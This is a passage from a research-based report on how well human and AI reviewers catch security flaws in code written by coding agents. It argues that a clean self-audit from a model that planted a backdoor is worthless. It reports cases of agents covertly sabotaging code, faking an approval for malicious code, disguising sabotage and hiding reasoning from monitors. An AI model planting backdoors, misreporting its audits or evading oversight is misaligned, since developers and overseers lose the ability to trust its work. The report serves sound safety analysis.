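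A chart on the same poster labels the other 60 credentials "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed some of them and taken them out without commenting. The 81.1% is therefore better evidence of how often nobody flagged a credential than of how often nobody noticed one.

Reviewers seem to take more care when a change is obviously about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests received more than twice as many review comments as others and were less likely to be merged. Reviewers have no such cue when a routine change contains a vulnerability. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes meant to tidy up code without altering its behaviour. A static analyser reported security findings in 49 of the merged pull requests, and just over half of these had introduced at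 least one new warning. Some were merged without any visible security check or discussion.

### What people add

Human reviewers comment on things that AI reviewers rarely mention. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also did this, but they asked what a change was for, discussed how to test it and explained the project's conventions as well.

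Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. The agents made over three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted roughly 14,500 from each group. Developers sometimes agreed that there was a problem but fixed it another way, so a rejected suggestion wasn't always a mistake. But they had to read about six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two from people.

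Knowledge of the organisation can matter more for security than general skill. In the 2022 experiment, the only person who noticed the password in the error log without being prompted worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Similarly, the person who requested a feature may know which reading of an ambiguous specification is correct.

A person can also delay a release or accept a risk on the organisation's behalf, and answer for that decision later. Atlassian left final decisions to human reviewers partly for this reason. But this only protects anyone if reviewers accept that checking security is their job. Three participants who missed the weak password hash said finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed a separate security assessment would take place. An agent's audit might well encourage the same assumption.

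The third advantage is that human reviewers' mistakes may differ from the model's. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and PHP, two large open-source projects, and found that reviewers had raised a broad range of concerns, covering 35 of 40 categories of security weakness. This finding doesn't show how often reviewers missed a weakness, or whether a model would have missed the same ones.

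Two findings suggest that people and agents may miss some of the same vulnerabilities. Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same errors when they worked separately, and people, like models, handle SQL injection much better than flaws without a familiar pattern. Suppose an agent misses 20% of vulnerabilities and a person misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 10% of vulnerabilities get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two reviewers gives 20%, so the person catches nothing that the agent missed. None of these studies measured that correlation for vulnerabilities.

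### Volume, habit and misplaced confidence

Human review appears to be getting less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source projects in AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for those that didn't. Because both rates fell, AI use can't be the whole explanation. The measure would also fall if people wrote as many comments as before on longer changes.

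The share of pull requests with any formal human review is easier to interpret. It stayed near 80% for pull requests without AI and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI. It dropped below 30% for accounts the study calls fleet operators, apparently people running many agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that many agent-written pull requests get no review, and that people who do get involved often direct the agent instead of checking its code independently.

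When no person reviews an agent's code, any review is often done by the agent that wrote it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 872 of them (94%) the agent was reviewing its own. These were only 0.3% of all the conversations studied, because most of the projects were long-established and people still wrote most of their code.

Approving changes out of habit is understandable when serious flaws are rare. If one change in a hundred is vulnerable, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. The vulnerable change may go undetected for years, so the reviewer gets little feedback that would break the habit.

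People who do read the code can still be too confident that it is secure. In the classic study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh, 2023), people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment tested an early assistant and measured writing rather than reviewing, so we can't infer from it how well someone would check a current agent's work.

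Newer studies suggest that the problem persists. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed and interviewed 15 professional engineers as they used AI assistants. The engineers trusted security-critical code about as much as routine boilerplate, and had begun to leave security considerations until the review. If that is common, a weak review does more damage than it used to. Expertise may not be a reliable defence either. In a study of Google's Gemini, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), participants who reported security experience tended to write less secure code, possibly because they were overconfident. The researchers hadn't expected this result, which was only a trend.

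Some people, however, favour code they believe a person wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted the bias, but most ignored the information. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but didn't scrutinise it differently.

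An obvious label may therefore make people a little more cautious, while everyday use makes them less cautious. Participants in an experiment also know they are being watched. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that there is little evidence on whether prolonged reliance on AI weakens experienced engineers' ability to audit security-critical code.

### Reading the agent's audit first

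A person often reads the agent's audit before looking at the code. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this helps or harms a security review when the agent also wrote the code. The closest is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. The developers worked from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a complete list of the planted problems that the researchers presented as AI-generated.

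GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them ended up reporting a median of 50%, exactly the same as developers who worked from scratch. If the developers had searched as well as they did without help, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, the combination would have found about 71%. (This is a rough estimate, because it mixes an average with a median.)

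One possible explanation is that GPT-4 and the developers found the same easy problems, but the developers' behaviour suggests the AI's review also anchored them. They kept most of its points and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without help. Developers with the AI's review reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They didn't save time or feel significantly more confident.

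Developers with the complete list usually reported every planted problem, but those given a poor review added little to it. This is worrying if the purpose of human review is to catch what the agent missed.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability and documentation, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In one review, GPT-4 reported no issues in a program that had four. This was the closest the experiment came to a self-audit that reports no problems, but at most four developers worked from that review, too few to show how such a report affects its readers.

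Liu and Gao summarise research on automation in other fields that distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Someone reviewing an agent's audit can therefore accept a false warning or miss a vulnerability that the agent didn't report. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. They may therefore help reviewers assess a reported vulnerability, but checking an audit that found nothing means repeating the whole review.

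Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers inspect the code before reading the automated review. Developers may dislike this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, found that developers generally preferred to have the AI's review up front, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

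## Can a self-audit make a deliberate backdoor look checked?

A self-audit can make a deliberate backdoor look checked, because the model that planted it also writes the audit report and can leave the backdoor out. A reader can't tell that model's clean report from an honest one, so the report is no evidence that the code is safe. There is little evidence that current models plant backdoors in ordinary programming work, but they are getting better at the skills this would take.

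Most research on self-audits concerns mistakes, which a model has no reason to hide and can often recognise when asked for a security review. A model that deliberately added a backdoor doesn't need a review to find it, so a self-audit will reveal the backdoor only if the model reports it.

Error rates measured on accidental flaws therefore don't carry over to deliberate backdoors. A model that finds 80% of its mistakes might report all of its backdoors or none of them, and a test on mistakes can't show which. A more capable model would make fewer errors in an honest report, but it could still leave out a backdoor on purpose. Repeating the audit doesn't help if the model never reports the backdoor, because ten clean self-audits then provide no more evidence than one.

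### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 1% of changes contain a backdoor, and an independent reviewer has the same error rates as in the earlier examples (20% missed, 10% wrongly flagged). Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer gives a clean report to 2 with a backdoor and 891 without one, so a clean report lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%.

If whoever planted each backdoor also controls the audit, all 10 backdoored changes get a clean report, as do the same 891 others. The chance that a change with a clean report contains a backdoor is then 10 in 901, or 1.1%.

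| Source of the report | Clean reports on the 10 changes with a backdoor | Clean reports on the 990 other changes | Chance of a backdoor after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 2 | 891 | 0.2% |
| Author of the backdoor | 10 | 891 | 1.1% |

The odds rule for repeated reviews also applies here: a clean report multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

P(clean report | backdoor) / P(clean report | no backdoor).

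This ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for the independent reviewer and 1/0.9, or 1.11, for the dishonest author. A clean report is reassuring only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that a clean report is less likely with a backdoor than without one. The slight rise from 1% to 1.1% is an artefact of the example, in which only changes without a backdoor ever get a warning.

The author's report and an independent one may be identical word for word. A developer who mistakes the first for the second will think the risk is about a fifth of its actual size. The audit can then be worse than no audit. If a clean result persuades the team to skip a human review that would have caught half of the backdoors, 10 get through instead of 5.

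The developer usually doesn't know which kind of report they have. Suppose the author controls the audit for only one in five of the backdoors, and the audit is as good as the independent reviewer at finding the rest. The risk after a clean report is then 0.4%, almost twice the figure for a fully independent review. The 1% starting figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often agent-written code contains a backdoor. A much smaller one would lower all the risks but hardly change the ratio between them.

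### Where a backdoor could come from

If a human contributor plants a backdoor and an agent later reviews the code, the agent has no reason to hide it, and its report is worth about as much as any outside review. (This isn't strictly a self-audit, because the model didn't write the backdoor.) The agent could still miss the backdoor more often than it would an accidental flaw, because the contributor wanted reviewers to overlook it.

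The agent may also have obeyed a prompt injection in a web page or project file. Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient towards their own insecure patches in this situation. A review in a fresh session should help, unless the reviewer reads the same material and obeys the same injection.

A new conversation doesn't help if the model itself is the problem, because the new session runs the same model. Someone may have tampered with its training so that it misbehaves in particular circumstances, or it may have developed aims of its own that a backdoor would serve. Review by a different model is a better safeguard, provided that model doesn't share the problem. Testing the model beforehand offers only limited reassurance. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it expected narrow misbehaviour caused by deliberately poisoned training data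 to be especially difficult to catch.

### Compilers, and a maintainer nobody suspected

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson explained that a tampered compiler could add a backdoor to a program while compiling it, and could pass the tampering on to any new version of the compiler it compiled. Someone could read every line of source code for both the program and the new compiler and find nothing, because the fault would be in the tool that compiled them.

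David A. Wheeler replied, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation, that a second compiler can expose the tampering. The checker first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should do exactly what the source code describes. The checker then compiles the same source code with both the new compiler and the suspect one, and compares the two outputs bit for bit. If compilation is repeatable and the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, the outputs will match exactly. The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain the same tampering.

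A match in Wheeler's comparison shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but the source code could still be harmful. No equally exact test exists for coding agents. Two models given the same task will write different programs, so a difference between the programs doesn't show that either contains a backdoor. A second model can give an independent opinion on the first one's code, which is useful but much weaker evidence.

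xz is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. For about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. The attack did not require a tampered compiler. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. By then, the releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

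Linux developers had accepted the releases because the maintainer had a good record. The record was real, but developers couldn't tell from it what the maintainer would do next, and the maintainer vouching for the new code had planted the backdoor. An agent's good record on accidental bugs has the same limitation. Freund, an outsider, noticed how the program behaved when it ran, so he didn't depend on anyone's review. He was also lucky, so the case is weak evidence that outsiders reliably catch backdoors.

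### Can an outside model find a backdoor?

BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma, tests whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled programs. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) explain that they added backdoors by hand to real open-source network software, including web servers and a remote-login server. The agents received only the machine code and standard tools for translating it into a more readable form. In most of the tasks with a backdoor, an agent had to report that one existed and locate the function containing it. Other tasks used clean programs to measure false alarms.

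Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models on 33 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each finding 49% of the backdoors. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46%. Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex flagged none, but with only 33 tasks in total, it was probably tested on few clean programs. GPT-5.4 found between 2% and 18% of the backdoors, depending on its reasoning setting.

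At these rates, a clean report from an outside model would be only mildly reassuring in the earlier example. A clean report from Gemini would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.6%, and one from GPT-5.2 Codex would lower it to about 0.5%. Gemini would also give 173 warnings per 1,000 changes, of which about 5 would be right. The calculation may slightly understate the models' ability to find backdoors, because an agent that suspected the right program but pointed to the wrong function got no credit.

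Grabowski and colleagues made no great effort to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily, so the models might do worse against a determined attacker. False alarms were also common, at 28% across the models. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro reported a backdoor in code that had none. Grabowski and colleagues would want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% in a practical malware detector, because nearly all the software it checks will be clean.

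In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function in which researchers had put a backdoor and saw that it ran a system command. It decided that this was probably a normal feature of the program and moved on without checking where the command came from. The model was an outside reviewer with no apparent reason to protect the backdoor. A developer who saw only its conclusion couldn't have told this mistake from a failure to find the function, or from a lie.

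These results probably understate how well current models review source code. Compilation removes the names and structure that make a program readable, and a team checking an agent's work normally has the source. The listed models are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026. But Thompson's lecture shows why compiled programs need checking too, and companies often distribute software without source code.

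### How likely Anthropic thinks deliberate backdoors are

Anthropic has assessed several times whether its own models might sabotage the company, and each time it has listed code backdoors as one possible route to catastrophe. In this scenario, a model leaves weaknesses in Anthropic's systems that later models could find easily but people would struggle to notice. Anthropic's ratings don't cover the broader risk that worries most developers, such as a backdoor in an online shop that could ruin its owner without contributing to any catastrophe.

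In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) judged the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible, though it couldn't reach a consensus on a precise probability. For backdoors, it relied on three considerations, each of which it found moderately reassuring: Opus 4 was very unlikely to have consistent aims that would lead to many attempts, monitoring and code review could catch clumsy attempts, and ordinary security measures would limit the damage.

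Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same overall rating for much the same reasons. Anthropic added that a model might support a backdoor by offering engineers innocent explanations for suspicious code. A clean self-audit could work as such an explanation.

Anthropic also argues that it would only need to catch a small share of the attempts, because one discovery would prompt a search for the rest. This is persuasive if there are many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 88% for twenty attempts but only 19% for two. Anthropic classes backdoors as a low-frequency risk, although it thinks a really useful one might take many attempts. The argument is less reassuring to a developer with one project and one clean report, who may never see the other attempts.

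METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the 2025 pilot and a separate February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with access to unredacted versions of both. Both times it agreed that backdoors added little to the expected risk of catastrophe, and found the evidence and reasoning for this sufficient. Its criticisms concerned the broader claims about the models.

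In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning might be simple enough for a model to do without writing it down, and that the evaluations might not reveal such reasoning. But METR thought this was unlikely and didn't think it created a significant risk of sabotage.

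METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. METR marked itself "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognise artificial scenarios as tests and behave better in them. Anthropic had also relied mainly on a small employee survey to establish the limits of the model's abilities. METR agreed with the overall rating, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. These doubts are indirectly relevant to backdoors, because Anthropic's first reason for thinking backdoors unlikely is that its tests found no dangerous aims.

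Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview inserted a vulnerability, the most likely cause would be the model working around a technical obstacle to finish its assigned task. The model would make such a change on purpose, but not to help an attacker. The reliability of a self-audit would then depend on whether the model mentioned the flaw. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would hide a vulnerability of this kind. Its monitoring did detect dishonesty about workarounds, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. That figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

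The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low in August 2026. The rating covers eight risks together, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic considers backdoors in particular more likely than before. The main reason for the change was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

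The August argument depends heavily on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out that many later steps treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. This reasoning is legitimate, but as with clean reports, finding nothing lowers the probability of sabotage only to the extent that sabotage would have shown up.

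In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the specific case on backdoors weak. Anthropic said it was confident it could reduce the risk and would spend what was necessary "if required". thezvi wanted it to specify in advance when that would be required and what it would do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so.

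### What models can do and what they do unprompted

Some tests tell a model to commit sabotage in order to measure whether it could. One requires the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. In 2025, Opus 4 couldn't avoid mentioning the side task in its written reasoning. By February 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as significantly stronger than earlier models at this kind of test. METR learned that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower, but it expected that further training could produce higher scores. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still struggled with subtlety, though less than its predecessors. The ability to carry out sabotage therefore seems to be growing. Because the tests told the models to commit sabotage, the results don't show whether any of them would choose to.

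The test behind the August rating is harder to classify. The UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, agents took 19 actions against real targets in ten of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and faked an approval for it.

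This goes beyond following instructions to sabotage, since the agent apparently chose the real target and the method itself. It is also a real example of an author's approval passing for someone else's. But the agent was working on a security challenge without its usual safeguards, which differs greatly from a coding agent planting a backdoor in a feature that a user has asked it to build. Anthropic also hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

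Evidence on unprompted sabotage is mixed. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank IST, describes other tests by the institute in which Mythos Preview didn't begin sabotage of its own accord. But when the researchers placed it in a conversation where earlier steps already leaned towards sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of previous models and often disguised what it was doing. A doubled rate can still be low, but the result suggests that a self-audit in the original conversation is a particularly bad check on sabotage, because the model would be continuing from the steps it is supposed to report.

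In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code. The models actually did this, but in high-stakes situations that the researchers had built. Such case studies show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it does. Also, a covert change to code is a backdoor only if it gives someone a way in.
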